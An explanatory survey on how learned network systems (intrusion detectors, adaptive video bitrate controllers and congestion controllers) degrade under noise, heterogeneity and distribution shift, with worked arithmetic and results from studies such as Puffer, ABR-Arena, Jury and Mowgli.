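# Robustness of learning systems to noise, heterogeneity and distribution shift in large networks

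## What changes between training and use in a large network?

Robustness is a model's ability to keep working when the conditions of its use differ from those of its training. Learned systems now choose the quality of streamed video, sort network traffic by application, flag intruders, learn jointly from phones and sensors, and carry out tasks on websites. All of them encounter links, devices and users that their developers never recorded. Developers usually test such a system first on held-out data, which are examples set aside from the same collection as the training data. A high score predicts good service only to the extent that the traffic in use resembles that collection.

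Suppose an insurance company trains a classifier to flag malicious connections on its own network. Routers record each connection's protocol, port, duration, and packets and bytes in each direction, and analysts label a sample of the records as malicious or benign. A manufacturer then installs the classifier in its own network, where machine controllers share the cables with office computers. Experiments on public datasets suggest that the classifier would be less accurate there. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest (a model that takes a vote among many decision trees) reached 95.08% accuracy on one collection of labelled traffic, UNSW-NB15, and 99.79% on another, TON_IoT. Its accuracy dropped sharply when the training and test data came from different collections.

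### Expected loss and three kinds of shift

Write x for a connection record, y for its label and f for the classifier. The insurer's examples come from a joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of meeting a given record together with a given label. A loss function L(f(x), y) puts a price on each verdict, for instance 1 for a wrong one and 0 for a right one. Expected loss is the average price over the distribution:

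R_P(f) = E_P[ L(f(x), y) ]

Nobody knows P exactly, so training minimises the average loss over the n recorded examples instead of the expected loss under P. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) state in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that with enough examples this average approaches the expected loss, provided that the cases in use follow the same distribution. The manufacturer's connections follow another distribution, Q(x, y), so its expected loss is R_Q(f). P is the training distribution, Q is the deployment distribution, and any difference between them is distribution shift.

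A joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. The manufacturer's network carries much more machine-control traffic than the insurer's, but a record with the same features is equally likely to be malicious in either. Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. Attacks are rarer at the manufacturer, but both attacks and benign traffic look the same as they did at the insurer. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so the same input now goes with a different outcome. A large encrypted upload at two in the morning means stolen files at the insurer, where nobody works at that hour, but a routine backup at the manufacturer.

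A little algebra separates the cost of changed inputs from the cost of changed meanings. Let ℓ_P(x) be the expected loss on record x when labels follow P(y | x), and ℓ_Q(x) the same under Q. Then

R_Q − R_P = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] ℓ_P(x) + Σ Q(x) [ℓ_Q(x) − ℓ_P(x)]

with both sums running over all records x. Under covariate shift the right-hand sum is zero, and the damage depends on whether traffic has moved towards records that the classifier already handled badly. Suppose it errs on 0.5% of web records and on 10% of control records. If control traffic makes up 5% of the insurer's network (lifts, heating), the overall error there is just under 1%. If it makes up half of the manufacturer's, the error is 5.25%. A shift towards easy records would lower the error. Rare kinds of traffic tend to be the badly handled ones, because the classifier had few examples of them, and it may also have relied on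 shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. Under concept shift the other sum is at work, and more data from the insurer cannot reduce it.

The two factorings describe the same distribution, so a label shift also changes P(x) and usually P(y | x). It helps to reserve the name concept shift for changes that class frequencies alone do not explain, but usage varies. Tamang and colleagues also count the arrival of entirely new classes as concept shift. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) records the names "real drift" for a change in P(y | x) and "virtual drift" for a change in P(x). *Towards Computational Performance Engineering for Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection* (2023) applies "concept drift" to any change of the joint distribution from one moment to the next. Drift, without an adjective, is distribution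 shift that unfolds over time, whichever factor changes. It can be abrupt, as when a new firewall is switched on, or gradual, as when staff move over to a new conferencing program and the mix of old and new traffic changes from week to week.

### What label shift does to an alarm

Label shift looks harmless, since each kind of traffic keeps its appearance. Its effect on a detector's alarms is nevertheless large. The usual measures, as *SoK* (2023), a review of industrial intrusion detection, defines them, start from counts of true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). Recall, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of attacks that the detector catches. The false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of benign traffic that it wrongly flags. Each of these concerns a single class, so label shift leaves both alone. Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share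 of alarms that are real, and it mixes the classes. If attacks make up a fraction π of the traffic, then

precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate]

Let the insurer's detector catch 99% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of benign traffic. For every 100,000 connections:

| Share of attacks | Attacks | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50,000 | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |
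| 1% | 1,000 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 99 | 999 | about 9% |
| 0.002% | 2 | about 2 | about 1,000 | about 0.2% |

Accuracy is 99% in every row, so a loss function that weights all mistakes equally gives the same average loss in each. Wherever the detector runs, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 99 (0.99 divided by 0.01), so odds of 1 to 1 become 99 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 1.

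The bottom row uses the attack rate from Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which assumes a site with a few tens of workstations, a million audit records a day and two intrusions a day that touch ten records each. One record in 50,000 then belongs to an intrusion. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. That share depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces it to 58%, while keeping full detection but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%.

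Axelsson thought that a security officer would soon learn to ignore such a system. Nobody had run comparable experiments in computer security, so he relied on studies of power stations and paper mills, which suggest that most operators lose trust well before half of the alarms are false. He also assumed the attack rate, noting that real figures were hard to get. His arithmetic has held up better than the details of his imagined site. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the fallacy remains in effect and that the field still lacks a clear idea of what a low false-alarm rate is.

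### Noise, heterogeneity and novelty

Noise covers errors, gaps, delays and irrelevant content in inputs, labels or feedback. For example, a router loses part of its log, a load report arrives half a minute late, or an analyst marks an attack as benign. Noise that is the same in training and use limits the accuracy any model can reach, but it is not distribution shift. It becomes distribution shift when its amount or kind differs between the two, for example when the insurer's routers count every packet and the manufacturer's count one in a hundred.

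Wrong labels in the training data need separate treatment, because the classifier learns to predict recorded outcomes, while the manufacturer's losses depend on the true ones. Let p be the true probability that a record is malicious. If analysts mislabel malicious and benign records at random at the same rate ε, below one half, the probability that a record is labelled malicious is ε + (1 − 2ε)p. This exceeds one half exactly when p does, so the best verdict on every record stays the same. If analysts instead label 30% of attacks as benign but label benign records correctly, that probability is 0.7p. A classifier that flags records above one half then flags only those with p above about 71%, even if it is trained on more data with the same bias.

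Heterogeneity means differences among the parts of a network. Statistical heterogeneity concerns their data. Each office or factory floor is a domain, a source of data with its own distribution, and the company's traffic as a whole is a weighted mixture of domains. If the training set contains every domain in the same proportion as the traffic in use, the overall distribution has not shifted, however unlike the domains may be. The average can still hide a bad corner: with 90% of traffic from offices at 1% error and 10% from factory floors at 20%, the overall error is a respectable-looking 2.9%. A shift occurs when the proportions change or a new domain joins. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) notes that industrial networks differ from office networks in their devices, their mix of protocols and their volume of traffic.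 It also cites an evaluation across three industrial datasets in which models lost up to thirty points of macro-F1 when they moved from one dataset to another. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages it over the classes.)

System heterogeneity means differences in hardware and connections. Floyd and Paxson (2001), in *Difficulties in Simulating the Internet*, described links that ranged from modems moving hundreds of bytes a second to optical fibre millions of times faster, and more than 400 distinguishable implementations and versions of TCP, the protocol that governs most Internet transfers. These differences are not distribution shift by themselves, since a slow phone may hold the same sort of data as a fast one, but they cause a shift when they determine whose data are included in training. For example, a training scheme that stops waiting for late devices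 will under-represent data from the owners of slow phones.

Open-world novelty, the appearance of classes, faults or situations absent from training, is a severe form of distribution shift because the training distribution gave the new class a probability of zero. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained only on dogs and cats, which has no correct label for a fox. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026), two traffic datasets from different institutions and years have attack labels that barely overlap, so the study rules out scoring a model trained on one by how well it names the attacks in the other. New classes also make it harder to estimate how common each class has become. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) studies label shift with one unseen class added, and its guarantees need extra conditions, such as a region of inputs that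 only the known classes occupy.

Detectors can also fail on familiar types of attack. *NetAgent* (2026) reports a comparison in which detectors were trained on one dataset, UNSW-NB15, and tested on another, CIC-IDS2017, using only the attack categories found in both. The best single-task detector's F1 fell from about 98% to 2.74%. The paper promotes a competing method, so the exact size of the drop deserves some caution.

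### Why networks are hard to sample

A representative sample of traffic would remove much of the difficulty, but it is hard to collect, partly because each node sees only part of the system. Floyd and Paxson describe a connection that crosses a fast, idle link but still sends slowly because another link on its path is congested. A log from the fast link shows the slow sending but not the congestion that causes it. Two log records can therefore match in every feature even though the network conditions that produced them differ.

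Network quantities are also heavy-tailed: most transfers are small, and a few enormous ones carry much of the total. Addie (2008) points out in *Snapshot Simulation of Internet Traffic* that a significant share of all bytes travels in long-lived flows, many of which outlast any feasible simulation, so waiting for a representative sample does not work. For quantities with finite variance, halving the error of an average takes four times the data. If the chance of a transfer larger than s instead falls off as s to the power −α, with α between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, and the typical error of the average over n transfers shrinks only as n to the power −(1 − 1/α). With α = 1.2, halving the error takes 64 times the data.

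Conditions also vary by place and time. Floyd and Paxson report that the median file transfer at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory was 4,500 bytes in October 1992, in a sample of 60,000, and 2,100 bytes five months later. The samples were large and the median is normally a stable statistic, so the traffic itself had changed. Between 1998 and 2000 the same median went from 10,900 bytes to 5,600, back to 10,900, up to 62,000 and down to about 10,000. The MBone, a system for transmitting audio and video, carried 20% of Internet data at one research site in the mid-1990s, 40% at another and over half at a third. On the day Floyd and Paxson wrote their passage on congestion, the path to one North American router was losing 33% of its packets, while the other North American paths in the same index were losing none. These figures are about 25 years old and some of the applications behind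 them have faded away, which is further evidence that conditions change over time.

The remaining obstacle is feedback, because a system's own actions change the data it observes next. This happens even in ordinary congestion control, which involves no learning. A sender lowers its rate when it detects congestion, so the packet timings in a log reflect the congestion along the whole path at that moment. Floyd and Paxson call such logs "shaped". They warn against replaying one in a simulated network with different links, because the sender would have behaved differently there and the simulation will produce plausible but inaccurate results.

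For systems that learn to act by trial and reward, feedback is part of the mathematics. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, use the standard form

s_{t+1} ~ P(· | s_t, a_t)

where s_t is the state at time t and a_t is the action: the probabilities of the next state depend on both. A different rule for choosing actions leads to different states, even if nothing else in the network has changed. When a video player asks for higher quality it fills the link, and its next speed measurement describes a busier link. Logs from an old controller therefore follow a different distribution from the one that its replacement will create, which is one of the difficulties for learned bitrate controllers on the open Internet. Chen and colleagues also list the places where an outside shift can enter such a loop, among them the observations, the actions, the dynamics of the environment and the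 delay between observing and acting.

The intrusion detector also has a feedback loop. If the manufacturer's analysts investigate only alarms, the attacks it misses stay labeled benign in the log, and the next version trains on that log. The detector's own misses therefore cause the one-sided label noise described above.

### What unlabelled inputs can and cannot reveal

Once the classifier is running, the manufacturer has many records but few labels. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) calls it unrealistic to label every data point at the speed of production data. The obvious alternative is to monitor only the inputs, which requires no labels, but this has a limit that better software cannot remove.

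Suppose that on Monday the manufacturer forbids remote logins from home, and employees who have not read the announcement carry on as before. The connection records look exactly like Friday's, but the remote logins are now violations, so P(y | x) has changed while P(x) has not. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) argues that any statistic a monitor computes without labels is some function T(x) of the inputs, so its distribution stays the same if the distribution of x does, whatever has happened to the labels. This includes the classifier's confidence and the disagreement between several fixed classifiers. In the paper's own tests, pure concept drift, where only P(y | x) changes, left every proxy measure exactly unchanged.

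Designers of label-free detectors can reply that it may be uncommon for the meaning of inputs to change while the inputs stay the same. *Time to Retrain?* explains that these detectors assume inputs and their meanings often change together. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) accordingly claims to detect only drift that alters the inputs, whether or not their meaning also changes. This is reasonable when a new attack campaign brings new traffic, but it does not help with Monday's rule, which changes the meaning of the inputs without changing the inputs themselves.

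Different kinds of shift can produce the same change in the inputs. The earlier detector, with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, was trained on equal numbers of attacks and benign connections. If its flag is the only input, the share of connections flagged falls from half in training to 1.98% at the manufacturer. Under label shift, this means that attacks make up 1% of the traffic, half of the alarms are false, and the detector misses 1% of attacks. Under covariate shift, a flagged connection is still malicious with 99% probability and an unflagged one with 1% probability, but unflagged connections are now so numerous that they contain a third of all attacks. The manufacturer cannot distinguish the two cases from the flag rate, which is 1.98% in both. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, without assumptions about the classifier,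 unlabelled inputs determine accuracy in use only if assumptions about the shift determine P(y | x), and that no estimation method works for every kind of shift.

Input monitors also raise false alarms. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) argues that the label-free methods of its time reacted to any change in the data, whether or not it affected classification. A new conferencing program would set them off even if the classifier handled it perfectly, adding to the false alarms analysts already receive.

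In the 1.98% example, analysts can usually tell covariate shift from label shift with only a few labels. If they check twenty random alarms, they will almost always find at most one false alarm under covariate shift, but they should find about ten under label shift.

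## Why do learned network controllers lose their advantage on the open Internet?

A program that sets video quality has plenty of labels to learn from, because within seconds of requesting a piece of video it has a record of how long the piece took to arrive. In simulators, developers have repeatedly used this kind of feedback to train controllers that beat hand-designed ones. But Yan (2020), in *Practical Machine Learning for Sequential Decision Problems on the Internet*, found that hand-designed algorithms still dominated both video streaming and congestion control. A controller's actions affect what it observes next, so developers have to train it in an environment that reacts to its decisions, and no simulator reproduces the Internet's reactions accurately.

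### Choosing video quality chunk by chunk

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores several versions of every chunk, from heavily compressed to nearly intact. The player downloads chunks into a buffer and plays them from there. Adaptive bitrate selection, or ABR, is the choice of a version for each chunk. Let B_i be the seconds of video in the buffer when the download of chunk i begins, T_i the download time and L the length of a chunk. When the download ends, the buffer holds

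B_{i+1} = max(B_i − T_i, 0) + L

and the picture has frozen for max(T_i − B_i, 0) seconds. Such a freeze is a stall. With three seconds in the buffer and a connection that carries 4 megabits a second, an 8-megabit chunk arrives in two seconds and nobody notices anything. If the connection slows to 2 megabits a second, the same chunk takes four seconds and the viewer stares at a frozen picture for one of them.

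Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, score a chunk as

Q_i − λ |Q_i − Q_{i−1}| − μ max(T_i − B_i, 0)

where Q_i is its picture quality, measured by its similarity to the source. The middle term penalises abrupt changes in quality. They set λ to 1 and μ to 100, so one second of stalling costs as much as 100 units of quality.

The main algorithms differ in how much they forecast. Buffer-based control (BBA) makes no forecast. It sets a limit on chunk size that rises as the buffer fills, and requests the best-looking version within that limit. MPC-HM, a form of model predictive control, forecasts speed as the harmonic mean of the last five measurements, works out the best plan for the next five chunks, requests the first, and then plans again. RobustMPC-HM is a more cautious variant. Pensieve uses a neural network to pick the version directly from recent measurements, without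 a separate forecast or planner.

### What a replayed trace leaves out

Pensieve's developers trained it by reinforcement learning. A policy assigns probabilities to actions a_t in each state s_t, and training adjusts the policy's parameters to maximise the expected total of discounted rewards,

J = E[ Σ γ^t r_t ]

where r_t is the reward at step t, here a score much like the one above, and γ is a number just below one that gives later rewards less weight. The training program plays many videos under the current policy. It then raises the probability of choices that led to unusually high totals and lowers the probability of the others.

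All this trial and error usually happens in a simulator or emulator that replays traces, which are records of how fast a real connection ran from moment to moment. If c(u) is the recorded speed at time u, a chunk of s bits requested at time t takes T seconds, where

s = ∫ c(u) du, from t to t + T

In the formula, a connection's speed does not depend on what the player requests. On real paths it does, because TCP typically starts a transfer with a small batch of packets and roughly doubles the batch each round trip until it detects congestion. Suppose the first batch is 15 kilobytes, a round trip takes 0.1 seconds and the link could carry 100 megabits a second. A 100-kilobyte chunk needs three round trips and arrives at 2.7 megabits a second. A one-megabyte chunk needs seven and arrives at about 11. If the trace comes from a player that requested only small chunks, the simulator will cap the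 connection at 2.7 megabits a second, and a policy trained there will learn never to request video above that rate. Yan and colleagues list other omissions, including variable round-trip times and other users' traffic.

Training on live viewers would avoid the need for a simulator, but the feedback is too noisy. Reinforcement learning has to detect how a slight change of action alters the reward, and stalls are rare. The same researchers estimate that it takes about two years of streamed video to distinguish reliably between two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15%. Live training would also expose real people to the controller's mistakes. *Mowgli* (Agarwal, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared video calls in a testbed under a controller that was still learning with calls under the standard one. With the learning controller, average bitrate was worse in 62% of calls, and 43% froze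 more.

### The Puffer trial

Puffer is a free website, run from Stanford, that streams American television channels and is also an experiment. It randomly assigns each session to an algorithm, and viewers do not know which one. The primary analysis covers 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of video, from about eight months of 2019.

| Algorithm | Learned part | Time stalled | Picture quality | Variation in quality |
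| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fugu | forecast of download times | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 0.74 dB |
| MPC-HM | none | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 0.79 dB |
| BBA | none | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 1.11 dB |
| Pensieve | whole decision | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 1.05 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | none | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 0.98 dB |

Fugu, the Puffer team's own algorithm, stalled about a third less than BBA and had slightly better picture quality. RobustMPC-HM stalled about as little as Fugu but had the worst picture quality of the five algorithms. Pensieve's picture quality was 0.3 dB below BBA's, and its small advantage on stalls was well within the statistical uncertainty. Only 4% of streams stalled, and the 95% confidence intervals for the stall ratios were between ±13% and ±21% of their values, even with at least two and a half years of video per algorithm.

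Yan and colleagues calculate that one year of video per algorithm is too little data to detect even a 20% improvement in stalling. Earlier papers claimed overall gains of 3% to 25% based on trace replays or on real-world tests that lasted hours or days. Part of the advantage that learned controllers seemed to lose on the Internet may therefore never have existed there.

Pensieve's result still needs explaining, because it had beaten BBA and both MPC schemes in its developers' own tests. Distribution shift alone is one possible explanation. Pensieve was trained on traces from an American broadband survey and Norwegian mobile networks, and the speeds in the broadband traces differed markedly from Puffer's. To test this explanation, the researchers retrained Pensieve on traces sampled from Puffer sessions and ran it against the original for a month in early 2020. The retrained version did better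 but was still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu. Matching the recorded speeds was not enough, as one would expect if replaying traces is itself part of the problem.

The comparison put Pensieve at somewhat of a disadvantage, because Pensieve maximises bitrate, while the trial measured picture quality and the other four algorithms received the quality of every upcoming version as an input. Pensieve had the second-highest bitrate, after BBA. Yan and colleagues also cite a study of a similar scheme at Facebook, by a team that included two of Pensieve's developers. The study covered 30 million streams and found no change in stalling beyond statistical noise.

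### How Fugu works

Fugu keeps the planner of MPC-HM and replaces only its forecast. For each version of an upcoming chunk, a small neural network receives the version's size, the sizes and download times of the last eight chunks, and statistics from TCP such as the round-trip time and the number of packets in flight. It returns a probability for each of 21 ranges of download time, from under a quarter of a second to more than 9.75 seconds. The planner then weighs every outcome by its probability. If v_i(B, K′) is the best expected total score from chunk i onwards, with B seconds in the buffer and K′ the chunk sent before, then

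v_i(B, K′) = max over versions K of Σ_t Pr[T(K) = t] × [score(K, K′, t) + v_{i+1}(B_new, K)]

where B_new follows from the buffer equation. The calculation looks five chunks ahead, about ten seconds. The server sends the first chunk of the best plan, measures how long it took, and calculates again.

The probabilities matter because stalls come from unusually slow downloads rather than average ones. Suppose the buffer holds two seconds of video, and a version of the next chunk takes one second to download with probability 0.9 and six seconds with probability 0.1. The expected download time is 1.5 seconds, so a planner using only that number predicts no stall. But the expected stall is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 seconds, which reduces quality by 40 units. On the live site, a version of Fugu with single-number forecasts spent five times as much time stalled as the normal one. Replacing the neural network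 with a linear model made stalling 2.5 times worse.

Training needs no simulator. Each download is a training example, and the network learns to predict its outcome from the inputs, as an ordinary classifier does. These examples come from sessions run with every algorithm on the site, so they include chunk sizes that Fugu's planner might have avoided. This reduces the feedback problem found in logs from a single controller.

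Fugu's performance depended heavily on where its training data came from. Yan and colleagues trained another copy with the same design, including the cautious planner, in an emulator that replayed the broadband traces. When they put it on the live site, they described its performance as "horrible" compared with every other algorithm. The age of the data mattered much less. The team retrained Fugu every night on the previous fourteen days of data, but versions trained in February, March, April and May 2019 did just as well in comparisons that ran until January 2020. They could not say whether Puffer's audience was stable or whether they already had enough data to make newer data redundant, and they did not rule out that the forecasts might fail for a viewer on an unfamiliar network.

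### The same algorithms outside Puffer

Puffer has one server and serves only the United States. Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues (*Into the Wild*, 2025) built a second testing platform, ABR-Arena, with servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai. Between February and June 2025 they streamed 510 hours of video to 11,156 people in 93 countries. They tested BBA, a copy of Fugu trained in February 2019, and two newer algorithms, Maguro and Unagi, which were trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator that replayed Puffer traces. Unagi's developers sampled the traces at random, while Maguro's sampled them to correct for the skew towards common conditions.

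Maguro and Unagi are the best performers to date on Puffer, followed by Fugu and then BBA. In ABR-Arena, however, Maguro spent 276.8% more time stalled than Fugu, and Unagi 264.8% more. Both stalled more than 3% of the time in São Paulo. BBA stalled about as little as Fugu, though its picture quality was worse. Even Fugu's stall ratio was 86.4% higher in São Paulo than in Ohio.

Judging by the retrained Pensieve, training on replayed traces from the right network can produce a policy that performs best on that network. These results suggest that the policy may still depend on regularities of the network and its audience that do not hold in Brazil, which would make them shortcuts. Fugu's forecasts of download times can also be wrong abroad, but they take recent measurements into account, and a planner that explicitly penalizes stalling uses them to choose the video quality.

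ABR-Arena has a small sample of 510 hours of video, only 20 of them from Mumbai. A sample of that size can reveal a fourfold difference, but it could miss a smaller yet still sizeable one, so the tie between BBA and Fugu on stalls is weaker evidence. The viewers were paid workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and their sessions averaged two minutes and 45 seconds. Playback begins with an empty buffer, so short sessions probably exaggerate stalling for every algorithm. Most of the servers were in commercial clouds, which may differ from the delivery networks of large streaming companies.

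Paying people to watch removed one bias. On Puffer, the 2019 copy of Fugu stalled about half as much in February 2025 as in February 2019, without being retrained. Hoffman and colleagues infer that people with poor connections gave up on the site while those with good ones stayed. A general improvement in home broadband would have the same effect, so the figure does not prove their explanation. Either way, Puffer now tests algorithms on easier connections than it did at the start.

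### Congestion control beyond the trained speeds

Congestion control sets how fast a sender transmits the data that ABR selects. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, while sending too fast fills the queues along the path until delays grow and routers discard packets. No central controller divides the link's capacity, so each sender has to infer the state of the path from its own acknowledgements, delays and losses. It should also leave a fair share for competing senders that it cannot observe.

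Remy, a program more than a decade old, searches automatically for control rules. The result is a table that divides a sender's observations into regions: the average gap between acknowledgements, the average gap between the packets that they confirm, and the current round-trip time relative to the shortest seen. Each region has a fixed action (m, b, r), which changes the number of packets allowed in flight from w to mw + b and sets a minimum gap r between packets. The search maximises

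U = log(throughput) − δ log(delay)

over simulated networks from a range that the designer chooses. Nguyen, Grant and Abraham, in *Generalization in Learned Congestion Control*, a student project from 2026, repeated the classic test of that range. One table came from training at a single link speed, 15 megabits a second, and another from speeds between 4.7 and 47.4. The specialist was better at exactly 15, and the generalist was better across its own wider range. They then ran tables like these at speeds from 1 to 1,000 megabits a second. On a scale where 0 means a full link without queues and each point lost means half the throughput or twice the delay, Remy's score sank to −1.88 on fast links. With no queueing, that score would mean using about 27% of the capacity.

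A likely cause is that the tables contain absolute quantities. At 1,000 megabits a second, packets arrive about 67 times closer together than at 15, so the observations take values that were rare in training, and a minimum gap between packets that suits the slow link can limit throughput on the fast one. The students also asked a language model to write and revise control programs. Whatever program it started from, it converged on rules that estimate how many packets the path can hold and scale their steps to that number. One such program scored between −0.22 and −0.48 at speeds from 39 to 1,000 megabits a second, although the evolved program in the main comparison did worse than the others at the training speed. No method was best both inside and outside its training range. The evidence comes only from simulations with two senders, unlimited queues and one round-trip time, so it is better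 evidence that the problem exists than of which solution is best.

Fairness fails in a similar way. *Achieving Fairness Generalizability for Learning-based Congestion Control with Jury* (Tian, Liao and colleagues, 2025) examined Astraea, a neural controller whose training reward includes a fairness term. Its developers had trained it on links of up to 100 megabits a second. Three competing Astraea senders divided the capacity of a 100-megabit link evenly, but they divided it unevenly when the link ran at 350 megabits a second with the same round-trip time.

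To share a link evenly, senders with large shares must give up more than senders with small ones. In classical TCP, every sender raises its rate by the same amount while the path is clear and halves it when the path is congested. Suppose two senders are running at 80 and 20 megabits a second on a 100-megabit link. Halving brings them to 40 and 10, and equal increases then take them to 65 and 35. This cycle shrinks the gap between them from 60 to 30, and the next shrinks it to 15. The rule works at any link speed because it relies only on a proportional cut and equal increases, not on particular speeds.

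Astraea instead learned to react to delay differently depending on its current throughput, and its inputs include the highest throughput it has observed. That input changes with link speed. On a 350-megabit link it takes values absent from training, and the neural network's response to them is unpredictable. Tian and colleagues tried removing the throughput inputs and retraining. The new model could hardly settle on stable shares even on the training links, because it needed those inputs to tell a large sender from a small one and so divide the link fairly.

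Their own controller, Jury, splits the task. Its neural network receives only signals that competing senders on the same link have in common, such as changes in delay and loss. It returns a range of permissible rate changes instead of one change. A fixed formula then selects a point in the range, lower for a sender that occupies much of the link and higher for one that occupies little. The sender can estimate its share without knowing the link's capacity. Suppose it has a fraction ρ of a full link that serves packets in order of arrival, and it raises its sending rate by a small fraction ε while the others stay put. Its throughput grows by the factor

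(1 + ε) / (1 + ρε) ≈ 1 + (1 − ρ)ε

When a sender raises its rate by 10%, its throughput rises by about 8.9% if it has 10% of the link, but by only 1.9% if it has 80%.

In emulated tests with three senders at 20 to 400 megabits a second, Jury averaged 0.94 on Jain's index, a measure of equal sharing on which 1 is perfect. Orca, a hybrid of reinforcement learning and the classical algorithm CUBIC, averaged 0.91, so Jury's typical advantage is modest. However, Orca's use of the link fell below 20% of capacity when the delay exceeded its training range. Jury's developers ran these tests themselves, and they note that its guarantee covers only competition among Jury senders and that it is still less aggressive than CUBIC when the two share a link.

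PCC Vivace starts each connection without a trained model and learns as it runs, so it has no training distribution to depart from. It raises and lowers its sending rate slightly, compares the results using a fixed performance formula, and moves the rate in the better direction. It adapts slowly because every comparison takes several round trips. Tian and colleagues found that on an emulated satellite link with a 0.8-second round trip, it built up long queues before it settled, and that on a mobile link with a rapidly changing speed, it could hardly keep up.

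### Learning less, from real connections

Some learned controllers have delivered gains outside the simulator, mostly because their designers restricted what the model can do. Agarwal and colleagues built Mowgli for video calls, where the usual controller is Google Congestion Control (GCC), a set of hand-written rules. GCC tends to make the right adjustment too late. In one example it took three seconds to slow down after the connection's speed dropped, and in another it took forty seconds to use newly available capacity. Its logs therefore contain better actions, but taken at the wrong times. When the researchers gave an idealised controller advance knowledge of each connection but limited it to actions from GCC's own log, it raised bitrates by 19% and cut freezing by 80%.

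Mowgli learns such rearrangements from logs alone, without experimenting on anybody's call. A function Q(s, a) estimates the long-term reward of action a in state s, and the policy learns to choose actions with high estimates. The danger lies in actions that GCC never took in that state, because a mistaken high estimate attracts the policy and no log entry contradicts it. Training therefore adds a penalty,

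α × { E[Q(s, a) for the policy's actions] − E[Q(s, a) for the logged actions] }

which pushes down estimates for actions that the policy favours and the logs lack. Without the penalty, freezing at the 90th percentile of calls rose more than elevenfold. Mowgli also learns a distribution of possible rewards instead of an average, since the same action can turn out well or badly depending on the network, and removing that feature raised the same measure almost tenfold.

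Mowgli raised bitrates by 15% to 39% over GCC on emulated connections, depending on the percentile, and reduced freezing by at least 60%. It also achieved higher bitrates than GCC on real mobile networks in four American cities, two of them absent from training, but the difference in freezing was not statistically significant. The team trained Mowgli on logs from its own testbed and calls, and had no access to a production service to test it on. Production services do collect suitable logs, and Microsoft has published some from Teams, its video-calling service, with measurements every 60 milliseconds.

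Alibaba's AliCCS has had such a trial. *Learning Production-Optimized Congestion Control Selection for Alibaba Cloud CDN*, by Zeng, Xu and colleagues, describes how it chooses between two established algorithms, CUBIC and BBR, for each connection to the company's video servers, rather than setting a sending rate itself. Their measurements had shown that video stalled less with BBR on 4G and with CUBIC on Wi-Fi. Mobile operators cap speeds by discarding packets, and CUBIC responds to these losses as if they were congestion. Under such a cap, its average throughput fell from 8,728 to 1,472 kilobits a second. AliCCS therefore uses a learned classifier to infer from TCP statistics whether a connection runs over Wi-Fi or 4G. When the classification is uncertain, the server keeps its default algorithm.

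In a month-long randomised test, AliCCS reduced stalling by 4.76% overall compared with using CUBIC for every user, by 9.31% on 4G and by 2.51% on Wi-Fi. The figures come from the company, and the Wi-Fi gain is puzzling because AliCCS should nearly always choose CUBIC there, the same as the default. The test also doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from predicting the network type and how much from simply using BBR. Zeng and colleagues report retransmission savings of 25.51% to 174.36% across Chinese provinces. A rate cannot fall by more than 100%, so these percentages are presumably relative to the new, lower rate, which would make the average province's 62.76% saving a fall of about 39%. Still, AliCCS has served two large short-video companies for over a year, a much longer exposure to real users than most learned controllers have had.

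Fugu, Jury, Mowgli and AliCCS have different jobs, but each limits the damage from a wrong estimate by a means other than free trial and error. Fugu uses a planner, Jury uses a formula, Mowgli is penalized for straying from the logs, and AliCCS can at worst pick the less suitable of two sound algorithms. Fugu, Mowgli and AliCCS also learned from the kind of connections they were to serve, or from logs of them. Jury instead learned in an emulator and relied on inputs that look alike at every link speed. Emulation is evidently good enough for some designs, since Yan reports that Indigo, which learned in emulation to imitate expert controllers, also performed well on the real Internet.

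These restraints limit how much the controllers can improve performance. AliCCS can never beat the better of CUBIC and BBR on a given connection, and Mowgli's improvements stay close to what GCC has already tried. The restraints also do not make up for missing data. Agarwal and colleagues trained one copy of Mowgli on logs from fast LTE and 5G networks and ran it on wired and 3G connections. Its median bitrate was 45.8% lower than that of a copy trained on wired and 3G logs, and its 75th-percentile freezing was about forty times higher. When the copy trained on wired and 3G logs ran on LTE and 5G, its median bitrate was only 1.8% lower than that of the copy trained for those networks. A copy trained on both sets of logs performed nearly as well as the specialist on each, but this approach requires a developer to have logs from both kinds of network.

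## Why do traffic classifiers and intrusion detectors fail on unfamiliar networks?

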